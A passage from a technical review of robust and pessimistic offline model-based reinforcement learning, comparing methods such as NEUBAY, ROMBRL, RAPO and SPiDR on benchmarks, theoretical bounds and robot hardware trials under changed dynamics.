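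The best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on the same datasets. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the study's 33 datasets. It did poorly on mazes, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing in the real simulator, which is also common practice for competing methods.

A version of NEUBAY without memory, which chose actions from the current state alone and so could not adapt, scored 75.8 on the 12 D4RL robot datasets, 4.3 points less than the full method. On nine NeoRL datasets it scored 66.8, which was 2.1 points more than the full method. Most of the performance on walking robots therefore seems to come from the long rollouts and other design choices. Memory mattered far more in the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero. Removing it cut the average score there from 43.2 to 1.3.

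Adding ensemble members makes training more pessimistic under a minimum, but under an average it mainly helps the ensemble represent the range of hypotheses better. The average D4RL score of NEUBAY, which uses an average, rose from 65.9 with 5 members to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

### When each approach should win

Averaging should do best when the dataset leaves out good actions and the agent can recover from a bad trial. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with two slot machines. The data come from only one machine, which pays out half the time. A strongly penalized agent plays that machine all 100 times. The adaptive agent tries the other machine, losing a little if that machine is worse and gaining much more if it is clearly better.

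The advantage is less clear on the benchmarks. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with narrow coverage. A penalty can help a great deal with narrow data. Adding one raised NEUBAY's score on the medium hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. But the best coefficient varied between datasets, and a large penalty lowered the average score across the 12 D4RL robot datasets to 57.4.

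Chen and colleagues, who developed ROMBRL, object that ensemble penalties are heuristics without formal performance guarantees. This is a fair criticism of penalties as people implement them, but it also applies to ROMBRL's robot experiments, where the size of the uncertainty set is tuned. A penalty is simple to add to an existing training program and is a reasonable choice when disagreement among the models tracks model error well.

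A better argument for worst-case training over adaptation is that the agent may not survive the trial that would show which model is right. Suppose that under C, the first risky action breaks the robot and ends the episode with a return of 2. Trying it still has an average return of 64, compared with 60 for the safe action, so an averaging policy accepts a one-in-three chance of breaking the robot, while the worst-case policy chooses the safe action. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its case for adaptive policies to settings where they will continue to improve through interaction.

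Some properties of a system also can't be identified in time. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes all sizes. The robot can learn how strongly its arm responds to commands from a few movements, but it can't determine the peg's size within a single attempt. If the size is uncertain, the farther box is the safer choice.

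Their method, SIRSA, combines the two approaches. An ensemble estimates the unknown parameters from recent transitions, and the spread of its estimates sets the width of the uncertainty set. The policy then maximises CVaR over that set, so it is conservative only about parameters that haven't yet been identified. In simulated control tasks, SIRSA had better worst-case performance in new environments than earlier methods that used only identification or only robust training. But learning to identify the parameters requires many training environments with known parameter values, which an offline dataset from a single system doesn't provide.

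## What robust training costs when the model is right

If the nominal model is exactly right and nominal training finds the best policy for it, no other policy can have a higher return in the real system. The robust policy can at best match that return, and may fall short because robust training maximises a different quantity. In the example with models A, B and C, the robust choice returns 4 less than the risky action if the real system behaves like A. The loss from robust training is the nominal policy's return minus the robust policy's return, both measured under the nominal model.

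When the nominal model is wrong, the robust policy can perform better than the nominal policy, as it does in that example if the real system behaves like C.

A test score may combine the performance a policy loses by being cautious with the performance it gains by avoiding model errors. If the policy trains in an exact simulator and is tested in the same one, the score reflects only the loss from caution. In offline benchmarks, the policy trains in learned models, and the "clean" test uses the simulator that produced the data. The learned models always differ somewhat from that simulator, so the clean score reflects both effects.

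### A limit on the cost

Kim and Sreenath, who developed RAPO, bound how far a policy's worst-case return can fall below its nominal return. They assume a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, rewards between 0 and 1, and a rectangular set. At each state and action, the set contains every next-state distribution within KL divergence ε of the nominal model. Then

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × √(2ε)

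The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that an adversary with budget ε can move at most a fraction √(ε/2) of the probability. As in the argument for penalties, this lowers the expected next value by at most √(ε/2)/(1 − γ). The loss can recur at every step, which contributes the remaining factor of γ/(1 − γ). The proof replaces √(ε/2) with the larger √(2ε), so the printed bound is twice as large as necessary.

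The bound on how much one policy's return differs between two systems also limits how much nominal return the robust policy gives up relative to the nominal policy. The robust policy's nominal return is at least its worst-case return. Its worst-case return is at least the nominal policy's, because robust training maximises that quantity. The nominal policy's worst-case return is within the bound of its nominal return. This argument requires training to solve the robust problem exactly.

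Quadrupling the budget ε doubles the limit on the loss in nominal return. With ε at 0.001, the limit is about 4 on returns of at most 10 when γ is 0.9, but about 443 on returns of at most 100 when γ is 0.99. In the second case, the bound rules out a total loss only if ε is below about 0.00005. Kim and Sreenath present ε as a setting that lowers nominal performance only at a controlled rate, but for long tasks the bound supports this only at tiny budgets.

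The actual loss may be much smaller. If the value of the next state is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 at every step, a budget of 0.001 lowers the expected next value by about 0.02, which adds up to about 2.2 when γ is 0.99. If the nominal model is deterministic, the set contains only that model, because giving any probability to any other outcome makes the divergence infinite. Robust training then causes no loss but also gives no protection.

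Seo and Bajcsy prove a companion result for their safety filter. In the worst case over a KL ball, the nominal policy falls short of the robust one by at most

2 × min(1, √2 × γ/(1 − γ) × √ε)

This limits what robust training can gain, and it also grows with the square root of the budget. Robust training with a very small uncertainty set therefore loses little and gains little.

A stronger adversary can also weaken a guarantee about the real system. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis) introduces RMBPO, which trains a separate pessimistic model alongside the nominal one. Its lower bound on the real return is the return in the pessimistic model minus several error terms, one of which grows with the total variation distance between the two models. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a distance of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed return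 by about 20, out of a maximum of 100. The bound treats the adversary's changes as ordinary errors, although they are meant to make the predicted return too low. In tests with changed physical parameters, RMBPO had fewer low-return episodes than ordinary MBPO, but sometimes performed worse under nominal conditions.

### Robust policies that win in the unchanged system

Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO occasionally beat nominal training even with unchanged physical parameters, which they attribute to less variable updates. Because the training simulator was exact in that case, no policy could have beaten an optimal nominal one. These results, like RARL's on the cheetah and walker tasks, show that nominal training had not found the best policy, so they are not evidence that robustness comes without a loss of performance.

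When Lin and colleagues replaced RRPI's worst member with a random one, the clean score fell on all 18 datasets. The pessimism probably made up for errors in the learned models and the critic, which raised the clean score more than the pessimism otherwise lowered it.

### Clean and noisy scores for the same methods

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL and other offline methods on nine D4RL datasets, with and without noise in the simulator. In the noisy tests, they added random noise to every state variable at each step, with a standard deviation of 5% of that variable's change. CQL, EDAC and RORL learn without a dynamics model, and RORL is designed to be robust.

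| Method | Clean | 5% noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | +0.6 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | −10.6 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | −10.8 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | −2.9 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | −17.1 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | −24.7 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | −16.7 |

ROMBRL scores 3.1 points lower than MOBILE in the clean simulator and 8.1 points higher in the noisy one. If these were the only two possible environments, ROMBRL would have the higher expected score whenever the chance of noise exceeded about 28%. Chen and colleagues consider its small deficit in the clean simulator an expected result of optimising for the worst case. RAMBO also trains against an adversary, but it scores poorly in both simulators.

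The changes in the last column are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues ran the noisy tests themselves but took the other methods' clean scores from OfflineRL-Kit, a public code library. The clean and noisy scores for those methods therefore come from different training runs, and some of the drop may come from runs that went badly for reasons other than noise.

Two cases suggest that this happened. On the medium-expert hopper dataset, MOBILE averaged 79.6 over three noisy runs with a standard deviation of 45.5, which fits two good runs and one failure. Excluding that dataset reduces ROMBRL's lead under noise from 8.1 to 5.0 points. RAMBO's low average comes largely from the walker, where it scored 13.7 on the medium dataset and 19.5 on medium-expert. Even without noise, its walker scores varied widely between runs.

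Doubling the noise from 5% to 10% also did little harm on the hopper. ROMBRL scored at least as well on all four hopper datasets, and RORL's score on the medium dataset rose from 100.1 to 104.7. If noise of this size barely affects a well-trained hopper policy, differences between training runs may explain much of the change in the weaker policies' scores. Testing each trained policy in both simulators would show whether they do.

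### A drone with a heavier payload

The comparison by Kim and Sreenath avoids this problem. They trained policies to steer a payload hanging from a simulated quadrotor along a set path. In familiar conditions, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In changed conditions, the payload weighed 0.5 kg, nearly twice as much as the quadrotor, the cable was 1 m long, and the range of random forces and torques was twice as large. The table gives the average tracking error over 10 trials, along with the crash rate in changed conditions.

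| Training | Familiar | Changed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Randomised simulators (PPO-DR) | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's error is 0.1 cm larger than the nominal policy's in familiar conditions and 8.8 cm smaller in changed ones. For EPOpt, the differences are 1.6 cm and 4.3 cm. So the accuracy lost in familiar conditions depends on the method, not only on how much it reduces error in changed ones. The table has no confidence intervals, so a difference of 0.1 cm could easily be due to chance.

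The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, defined as the quadrotor touching the ground, tilting by more than 60 degrees or straying more than a metre from the path. This favours the nominal policy most, because it crashed most often. Kim and Sreenath say that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the true sample size is unclear. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

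### What clean scores leave out

Lin and colleagues report clean D4RL scores for RRPI, averaged over four training runs, and mostly take the scores of other methods from the original papers. The next table averages the scores over six datasets for each robot. EPQ learns from the data without a dynamics model.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker | All 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRPI | 77.5 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
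| PMDB | 81.6 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| EPQ | 75.1 | 93.5 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| RAMBO | 74.6 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 68.0 |

Every policy here runs in the simulator that produced its data, so the table doesn't show whether the policies are robust to a heavier robot or a slippery floor. EPQ uses no uncertainty set over the dynamics and comes within four points of RRPI.

The methods' ranking in the clean simulator is a poor guide to their ranking in the noisy one, even if bad training runs explain part of the difference. EDAC and ROMBRL are 0.2 points apart in the clean simulator and 25 points apart in the noisy one. CQL has the lowest clean score of the seven methods but ranks fourth under noise.

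Clean scores are also an imperfect measure of how much performance robust training sacrifices. RRPI scores about four points below PMDB on the cheetah, perhaps because stronger pessimism helps less in a simulation where falling doesn't end the episode. RAMBO's low walker average, however, includes scores of 0.0 on the random dataset and 1.6 on the expert one, which look like the result of failed training rather than a cautious policy.

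### Choosing the strength of the adversary

A designer sets the adversary's strength through the radius of the uncertainty set, the number of ensemble members or the weight on the adversarial loss. Theory gives a usable radius only in special cases. In practice, designers fix a value in advance, copy one from a similar task, or try several and keep the best.

Chen and colleagues fixed ROMBRL's KL budget at 10 for all their experiments. For a single state variable with constant predicted noise, this allows an average shift of about 4.5 standard deviations if every prediction moves equally. They also tried budgets from 1 to 50 on one hopper dataset. A small budget was enough at 5% noise, but at 20% noise a budget of 1 was too small, and 20 or 50 restored performance.

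The number of ensemble members affects both accuracy and computing time. RAPO gained little beyond 16 simulators, so a designer could reasonably stop there. The choice is harder if training uses a hard minimum over the members, because each added member also makes training more pessimistic.

Many researchers choose these settings by testing policies in the real simulator, which can hide how much robust training lowers scores. Rigter and colleagues published scores for RAMBO with and without its adversary. With five-step rollouts, the adversary lowered the total score on the four walker datasets from 234 to 171. Someone who picked the better setting for each dataset would report 234, and the 63-point loss would not appear in their results. Over all 12 datasets, they would report a total of 805, compared with 740 with the adversary always on and 684 with it always off.

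Picking the best result also favors settings that scored well by chance. If three settings are equally good and their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5, the highest score will overstate true performance by about 4 points on average.

By contrast, tuning the radius in a perturbed simulator overstates the protection a designer could achieve without knowing the change in advance, because it picks the radius that suits that particular change.

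Chen and colleagues tested the methods without such tuning on a simulated tokamak, a fusion reactor whose plasma the methods had to control. Every method used settings copied from a walker dataset. With noise in the simulator, the average tracking error was 47 for ROMBRL, 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. They didn't run a test without noise, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unsuitable settings and how much from noise.

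A fairer way to measure the loss in return from robust training is to train the same program at several radii, including zero, and report each one's scores with and without a change in the dynamics. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) does this in a small game with several agents. With no change in the dynamics, the average return fell from 0.366 at radius zero to between 0.33 and 0.35 at positive radii, a loss of roughly 4% to 10%. Under a substantial change in the dynamics, every positive radius improved the return, but beyond a radius of 0.2 the return stayed between 0.254 and 0.262. With only three training runs per radius, the differences among the larger radii may be due to chance.

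### Extra computation

Finding the worst of five ensemble members takes five model predictions and five critic estimates per transition, while nominal training takes one of each. Networks can make these predictions in parallel, so training time usually grows by less than a factor of five. RAPO's two adversaries also add simulation steps to every update, but all its runs in the ensemble-size tests finished within 45 minutes.

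Retraining the model also takes time. On one graphics processor, Chen and colleagues measured 31.9 milliseconds per training epoch for ROMBRL, 28.1 for RAMBO and 18.0 for MOBILE. ROMBRL took 77% longer than MOBILE but only 13% longer than RAMBO. All three used about 1.6 gigabytes of memory. The extra time is needed only during training, because the finished policy chooses actions as quickly as any other network of its size.

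A method can instead add robustness at deployment, with extra computation before each action. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves a nominally trained policy unchanged and adds a planner. The planner simulates possible actions in a learned model, shifts each predicted next state within a small radius towards states to which the critic assigns lower values, and selects the actions that still do well. It also cuts a rollout short where the ensemble members' predictions diverge. On a robot-arm task, removing this cutoff made the planner perform worse than the original policy.

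This method lets a designer choose the radius after training, or switch off the planner to get the nominal policy back. In tests on a hopper with a changed torso mass, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, while 0.12 lowered the return. But the robot has to simulate the planner's rollouts before every action, which may take too long on a small onboard computer.

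## Results when the deployed dynamics differ from the data

A robot's dynamics can change after data collection as parts wear or loads get heavier, and no two units of the same model behave exactly alike. In *SPACE* (2026), a policy learned to move a box from the floor to a desk using 50 demonstrations on one robot. It succeeded 98% of the time on that robot but 18% of the time on another unit of the same model with the same controller. The suspected causes are wear, manufacturing variation and small differences in set-up, such as cable tension. The policy imitated demonstrations and used no ensemble, but the drop indicates how much an unplanned change at deployment can reduce performance.

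### Why the members do not spread towards a later change

A later change can affect something that the data determined very precisely, and there the members of a learned ensemble agree.

Take the walking robot that weighs 19 kg and later carries 15 kg. Suppose its acceleration is force divided by mass, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Each member then has to estimate one number, 1/mass. With 10,000 transitions and a typical force of 20 newtons, the standard error of that estimate is

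0.5 / (20 × √10,000) = 0.00025 per kg

The true value is 0.0526 without the payload and 0.0294 with it, a difference of about 93 standard errors. Bootstrapped members would differ from each other by roughly one standard error, so no ensemble of practical size would include a model close to the loaded robot. With four times as much data, the difference grows to 186 standard errors. Real networks fit less exactly, but more data from the unloaded robot still narrow the ensemble around that robot's dynamics, unless the designer adds something like the UDUC loss.

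Disagreement between the networks can't reveal such a change either, because it depends only on their inputs. In one test in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm pushes a box towards a target, and a hidden weight moves the box's centre of mass to the right without changing how the scene looks. Given the same image and action, an ensemble makes the same predictions, and so has the same disagreement, with or without the weight.

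Robust training may still help indirectly. A payload could make the robot stumble into postures that are rare in the data, where the ensemble members' predictions differ. A policy trained against the worst member may stay further from those postures or recover from them better. This protection doesn't require any member to resemble the loaded robot, but the ensemble provides no estimate of how large it will be.

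### Three models that agree on the wrong return

In the example with models A, B and C, all three predict a return of 6 for the safe action. Suppose a payload reduces the safe action's real return to 1 and does not affect the risky action.

| Action | Predictions of A, B, C | Largest difference | Return with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky | 10, 9, 2 | 8 | 10, 9 or 2 |

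Worst-case training selects the safe action because its lowest return across the models is 6, but in deployment the action returns 1. The risky action would return at least 2, even if model C is right about it. Nominal training in model A and averaging over the models both select the risky action, so they do better than the robust policy by 1, 8 or 9 points, depending on which model is right about that action.

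A different adversary over the same members would not lower the value of the safe action, because all three members predict 6 and any weighted average of their predictions is also 6. A disagreement penalty makes the problem worse, because it lowers the value of the risky action but not the safe one. RAMBO and ROMBRL could retrain the models to predict less than 6, but their data-fit terms penalize this if the safe action is common in the data, as safe actions often are.

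Under other changes, the safe action would still be the robust choice. If the payload took 5 points from both actions, the safe action would return 1 and the risky one 5, 4 or −3, so the differences between them would not change. If the payload made the robot behave like C, the robust policy would take the safe action and return 4 points more than the risky one. The three models contain no information about which of these changes will happen.

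### RobustRLlib: the same policies under growing changes

RobustRLlib, a library that Chen and colleagues (not the group that developed ROMBRL) released in October 2026, provides a much broader test. It evaluates policies under 273 perturbation configurations, each either one kind of change at one strength or a combination of changes. Every method trains with five random seeds. The policies are then frozen, so they can't learn from the changed system, and each runs for 20 episodes per configuration.

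The main comparison uses 220 of the configurations, half for online methods and half for offline ones. It covers 14 robust methods and six standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. The changes fall into four levels by size. For the three simulated walking robots, the mildest level raises or lowers gravity, body dimensions or actuator strength by 10%, and the most severe level changes them by 40%. Other tasks vary friction, wind or engine power.

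Scores fell for both the robust and the standard methods as the changes in dynamics grew. The robust methods' average lead shrank by about half, from 10.3 points at the mildest level of change to 5.1 points at the most severe.

These two averages mix very different methods. Six of the 14 robust methods and two of the six standard ones learn online. Online and offline methods run on partly different tasks, so factors unrelated to robustness could affect the gap between the groups. The standard group also includes MOPO, which trains in a learned ensemble with an uncertainty penalty.

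A cleaner comparison subtracts from each robust method the score of its own base learner, the standard algorithm it builds on. Chen and colleagues report this for five families of methods:

| Family | Methods compared | Gain over base learner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the simulator during training | 2 | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, changes the learning rule | 3 | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
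| Offline, changes the learning rule | 1 | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, generative dynamics models | 3 | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

The generative family is the closest to worst-case training in a learned ensemble. Its three methods build on IQL (implicit Q-learning), which learns directly from the dataset without a dynamics model. They score 9.8 points above the average of the six standard methods but only 2.5 above IQL, so most of their advantage over the standard methods comes from IQL itself. The interval for the 2.5-point difference includes zero, and the data are consistent with anything from no benefit over IQL to a benefit of nearly 5 points.

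The contrast with the first row fits the argument about direction. DR-SAC, one of the methods in that family, trains on walking robots with gravity, body dimensions and actuator strength varied by up to 10%. The tests change the same three properties, and the mildest test level is at the limit of that range. The offline methods learn from about a million transitions per task, all from the unchanged simulator. Chen and colleagues also suggest that fixed datasets may cover too few of the tested changes and that cautious offline updates may limit the gains. The second row is harder to interpret because two of its three methods train for about 5 million steps, while their base learner, PPO, trains for 2 million.

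In separate tests on the one-legged hopper, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. A method that trains against corrupted observations did best when the observations or actions were wrong. The best offline method depended on the type of change, and the type a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

Chen and colleagues then applied several changes at once to the strongest online method and the strongest offline one. The hopper faced altered friction, mass and actuator strength, occasional pushes, motor noise and a delay of one or two steps before each action. Both methods' scores fell to less than half their normal level on the hopper and on a second task, in which an arm pushes an object. Neither method uses an ensemble of dynamics models, so the result shows how hard combined changes are to handle but doesn't test ensemble training.

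### How the library's methods differ from the originals

RAMBO is missing from the table of gains because it has no matched base learner in the library. On the walker, one of the six offline tasks, Chen and colleagues also set the weight of RAMBO's adversary to 0, which reduces the method to ordinary training in an ensemble of learned models. Their version also includes a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions throughout training. RAMBO's scores in RobustRLlib therefore can't show how much its adversary helps under a shift.

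ROMB, the library's version of ROMBRL, sets the coefficient of the Stackelberg term to 0, so its policy update doesn't account for the model's response. ROMB also weights the data-fit loss by 3,000. If the two losses have similar scales, this is equivalent to a weight of about 0.0003 on the return, which is RAMBO's usual setting. The library therefore tests something close to RAMBO with IQL as the learner.

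The library's version of PLR-PVL also differs from the original. It chooses among three models separately for every sample, while the original prioritises whole world models during training. Both use positive value loss, which doesn't reliably identify bad cases. The third member of the family, FWM, has no adversary and uses one generative model to simulate several steps ahead, given a target for the future return.

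The average gain of 2.5 points does not estimate what worst-case training adds, because it combines one method that does not search for a bad case, one whose rule may not find one, and one without its distinguishing update. A direct test would train the same policy in the same learned ensemble with and without the adversary, then run both versions at all four levels.

### A tokamak that is itself a learned ensemble

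Chen and colleagues, who developed ROMBRL, also tested it on a simulated tokamak, where the controller adjusts heating power, torque and other inputs. Its three tasks are to make plasma pressure, density and rotation follow targets from past experiments at DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. Each method learned from 111,305 transitions, and Chen and colleagues added the same 5% noise in testing as they did for the walking robots. The table gives the tracking error averaged over three training runs.

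| Method | Pressure | Density | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 70.9 | 60.0 | 10.6 |
| CQL | 78.4 | 87.3 | 39.2 |
| COMBO | 84.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| EDAC | 63.4 | 112.5 | 95.4 |
| MOBILE | 133.9 | 75.0 | 257.6 |
| RAMBO | 121.1 | 81.3 | 300.3 |

The rotation task accounts for most of ROMBRL's lead over the other model-based methods. Across the three runs of that task, the standard deviation of the error is 260 for RAMBO and 154 for MOBILE, so at least one run of each probably failed badly. Without the rotation task, ROMBRL still has the lowest average error at 65, followed by COMBO at 76.

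The same simulated tokamak generated the training data and was used to test the policies. This "ground truth" plant is an ensemble of recurrent neural networks that other researchers had fitted to records from DIII-D. If all the networks fail to reproduce an instability that occurs in the real plasma, the instability is absent from both the data and the test, and a policy that would trigger it is not penalized.

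The mismatch in these tests therefore consists of estimation error and the added noise. Estimation error may be unusually easy to reduce here, because one neural network is trained to imitate others that probably have similar smoothness. ROMBRL had already scored well under noise on deterministic walking robots, and these results show that it also does so on a highly random system. They don't show how it would perform with worn components or in a new operating regime at DIII-D.

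### Simulated ensembles on real robots

In the earliest hardware trial described here, from 2018, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues used three small Phantom robots as fingers to push a 0.34 kg cylinder along a moving target's path (*Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*). They trained one policy in a simulator with the correct mass and another with a mass of 0.4 kg, which is 18% too high. They trained a third on a simulated ensemble, with masses drawn at random around 0.4 kg with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg, so the true mass was two standard deviations below the ensemble's centre. The table gives the average distance from the target over ten runs.

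| Mass in training | Error in simulation | Error on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.1 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.4 kg (wrong) | 2.65 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Varied around 0.4 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

On the hardware, the wrong mass added 1.07 cm to the error, and varying the mass during training removed 0.88 cm of that. Unlike many later comparisons, this one includes nominal baselines on the same physical system, one with the right model and one with a wrong model. But the policy trained on varied masses maximized average reward rather than worst-case reward, and the model error was in the one parameter that Lowrey and colleagues had chosen to vary. All three policies also trained with small random shifts in the position of the robots' bases, so even the two baselines saw some variation.

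SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds pessimism to this kind of training. In the problem that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, set out to solve, the policy has to collect reward while keeping an expected total cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Domain randomisation trains it on simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters and checks the average cost over all of them. The real cost can be higher than this average, by at most

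γL/(1 − γ) × (average distance between simulated and real next states)

where L limits how fast the future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. With γ at 0.99 and L at 1, an average distance of just 0.01 can add about 1 to the total cost.

Nobody can measure this distance before deployment, so SPiDR replaces it with disagreement among simulators. At each step of a simulated episode, it also simulates the chosen action in n other simulators with different parameters. It calculates the variance of their predicted next states, sums it over all state variables, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to that step's cost. An action whose outcome depends strongly on the uncertain parameters therefore uses more of the safety budget.

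As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within its budget on the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. They expect disagreement among the simulators to be a good substitute for that term when the real system is close to the simulated ones. However, if the simulators differ in friction but all use the same mass, adding a payload to the real system doesn't change the penalty. A learned ensemble has the same weakness, but with simulators, a designer who expects payloads can vary the mass too.

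As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots without using data from either in training. SPiDR's policies stayed within their safety budgets, which standard domain randomisation did not do reliably, and they performed the tasks as well or better. Because domain randomisation also trains on varied simulators, this comparison measures the benefit of the penalty, not of having an ensemble.

RobustRLlib tests SPiDR and domain randomisation on a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, with friction, mass, damping or delay outside the training range. Both scored 99.6% on performance, but SPiDR kept the arm's joints within their cost budget in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in none. Much of that difference may come from training the domain-randomised policy without any cost constraint. A constrained policy without the disagreement penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

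### Learned models on real robots

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trains a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using a learned ensemble of five output layers on one shared recurrent network. It subtracts λ times the variance of the five predictions from the policy's reward, which makes it a penalty method like MOPO rather than worst-case training. A later version, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, calls the method RWM-U.

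In simulation, a λ of 1 produced good walking. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk when tested. At 2 or above, they mostly stood still.

For the hardware trial, the real robot walked under random velocity commands for about an hour and recorded 180,000 transitions. Li and colleagues trained a policy on these data and show the robot walking with it in a video. They report no success rate for the hardware, and they ran the baselines that lack a penalty only in simulation. The same robot produced the data and ran the policy, so the trial concerns estimation error.

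The paper presents the result as free of any physics simulator, but according to an appendix, adding simulated data with contact labels produced more stable policies that transferred reliably to the robot. The real recordings lack the foot and knee contact labels needed to compute the reward, and the penalty alone did not make training fully stable.

Dai and colleagues tested the most severe changes in these hardware trials, a heavy payload and an oiled floor, on their two-legged robot. They succeeded by updating the dynamics model after the change, not by using an ensemble that had covered it in advance.

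| Trial | Models used in training | Change on the robot | Baseline on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowrey and colleagues | Simulated ensemble | Object lighter than assumed | Single simulator, right and wrong mass |
| As and colleagues | Simulated ensemble | Simulator to real robot | Domain randomisation |
| Li and colleagues | Learned ensemble | None | None reported |
| Dai and colleagues | Learned model, updated after the change | Heavy payload, oiled floor | Original policy |

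None of these four trials used a robot with changed dynamics to compare worst-case training in a learned ensemble with nominal training. The two trials with simulated ensembles give reasonable evidence that varying the right parameters helps, but the evidence for learned ensembles under deployment shift still comes from simulation.

### Better predictions without better walking

Even when the robot has not changed, the disagreement of a learned ensemble can be far smaller than its prediction error. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the ANYmal D dynamics model from its released code and measured ensemble disagreement, the uncertainty estimate that RWM-U uses. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error over 100-step rollouts. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate.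 If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their real standard deviation is about 17 times the predicted one.

Singh also built a new simulator of the robot by hand and used it to test policies trained inside learned models. Its physics differ from those of the simulator that produced the original training data. Policies trained in the released model walked in the new simulator, but those trained in the models that Singh built from scratch, on far less data, all fell or stood still. One of these models still predicted the new physics more accurately one step ahead than the released model did.

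Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from the new simulator. All 18 predicted the new physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 update steps were enough to make the model unsuitable for policy training.

This means that a lower prediction error after an update is not enough reason to trust the retrained policy. The success of Dai and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they used a different robot, model and update procedure. A more promising check, which Singh tried only as a secondary test, is to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each updated model. How well the policy walked in a model was a good guide to whether that model would produce a working policy.

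## Adding a margin for changes that the data do not show

A learned ensemble narrows around the system that produced the data, so it can account for estimation error but not for deployment shift, such as an added payload. A design that must also handle deployment shift needs a separate margin. The methods below differ in where they add this margin and in how much the designer must know to set it.

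### One worst case inside another

The clearest theoretical version is the "double pessimism" of Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts with a set like Uehara and Sun's, which contains every candidate model that fits the data well enough. It then surrounds each of these models with a ball of dynamics that the deployed system might have. The objective is

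max over π of [ min over P in the fitted set of ( min over P̃ in the ball around P of J(π, P̃) ) ]

Suppose the data show that a robot slips with probability 0.04, give or take 0.02, and the designer allows for a new floor that changes this by up to 0.1. The policy then has to work for slip probabilities up to 0.16. With 100 times as much data, the uncertainty about the old floor shrinks to about 0.002, but the allowance for the new floor stays at 0.1, so the worst case falls to about 0.142.

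Blanchet and colleagues compare the trained policy with the optimal robust policy, which has the highest worst-case return over the ball around the true data-generating dynamics. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall in worst-case return shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The theorem has four main requirements:

- The ball is rectangular.
- The fitted set contains the true dynamics of the system that produced the data.
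- On the recorded states and actions, every model in the fitted set gives nearly the same worst-case next values as the true dynamics.
- The data cover the states and actions that the optimal robust policy would visit under every system in the ball around the truth.

The coverage requirement is much stronger than for estimation error alone, where the data need to cover one good policy in one system. A ball based on total variation distance lets the adversary send the robot, with a small probability, to any state, so the dataset has to include the robust policy's action in every state. If the states are continuous and the data are spread smoothly over them, the adversary can also concentrate this probability in an ever smaller region, which makes the coefficient in the bound infinite.

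For balls based on KL divergence, the bound also grows exponentially with episode length and is inversely proportional to the radius. It therefore gets looser as the ball shrinks, which suggests that it reflects the proof technique more than the difficulty of the problem.

If the fitted set contains the old system and the deployed system lies in the ball around the old system, the doubly worst-case return is a lower bound on the deployed system's return. The method takes the ball as an input, and the theorem provides no guidance on its size.

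### Penalising sensitivity to the model

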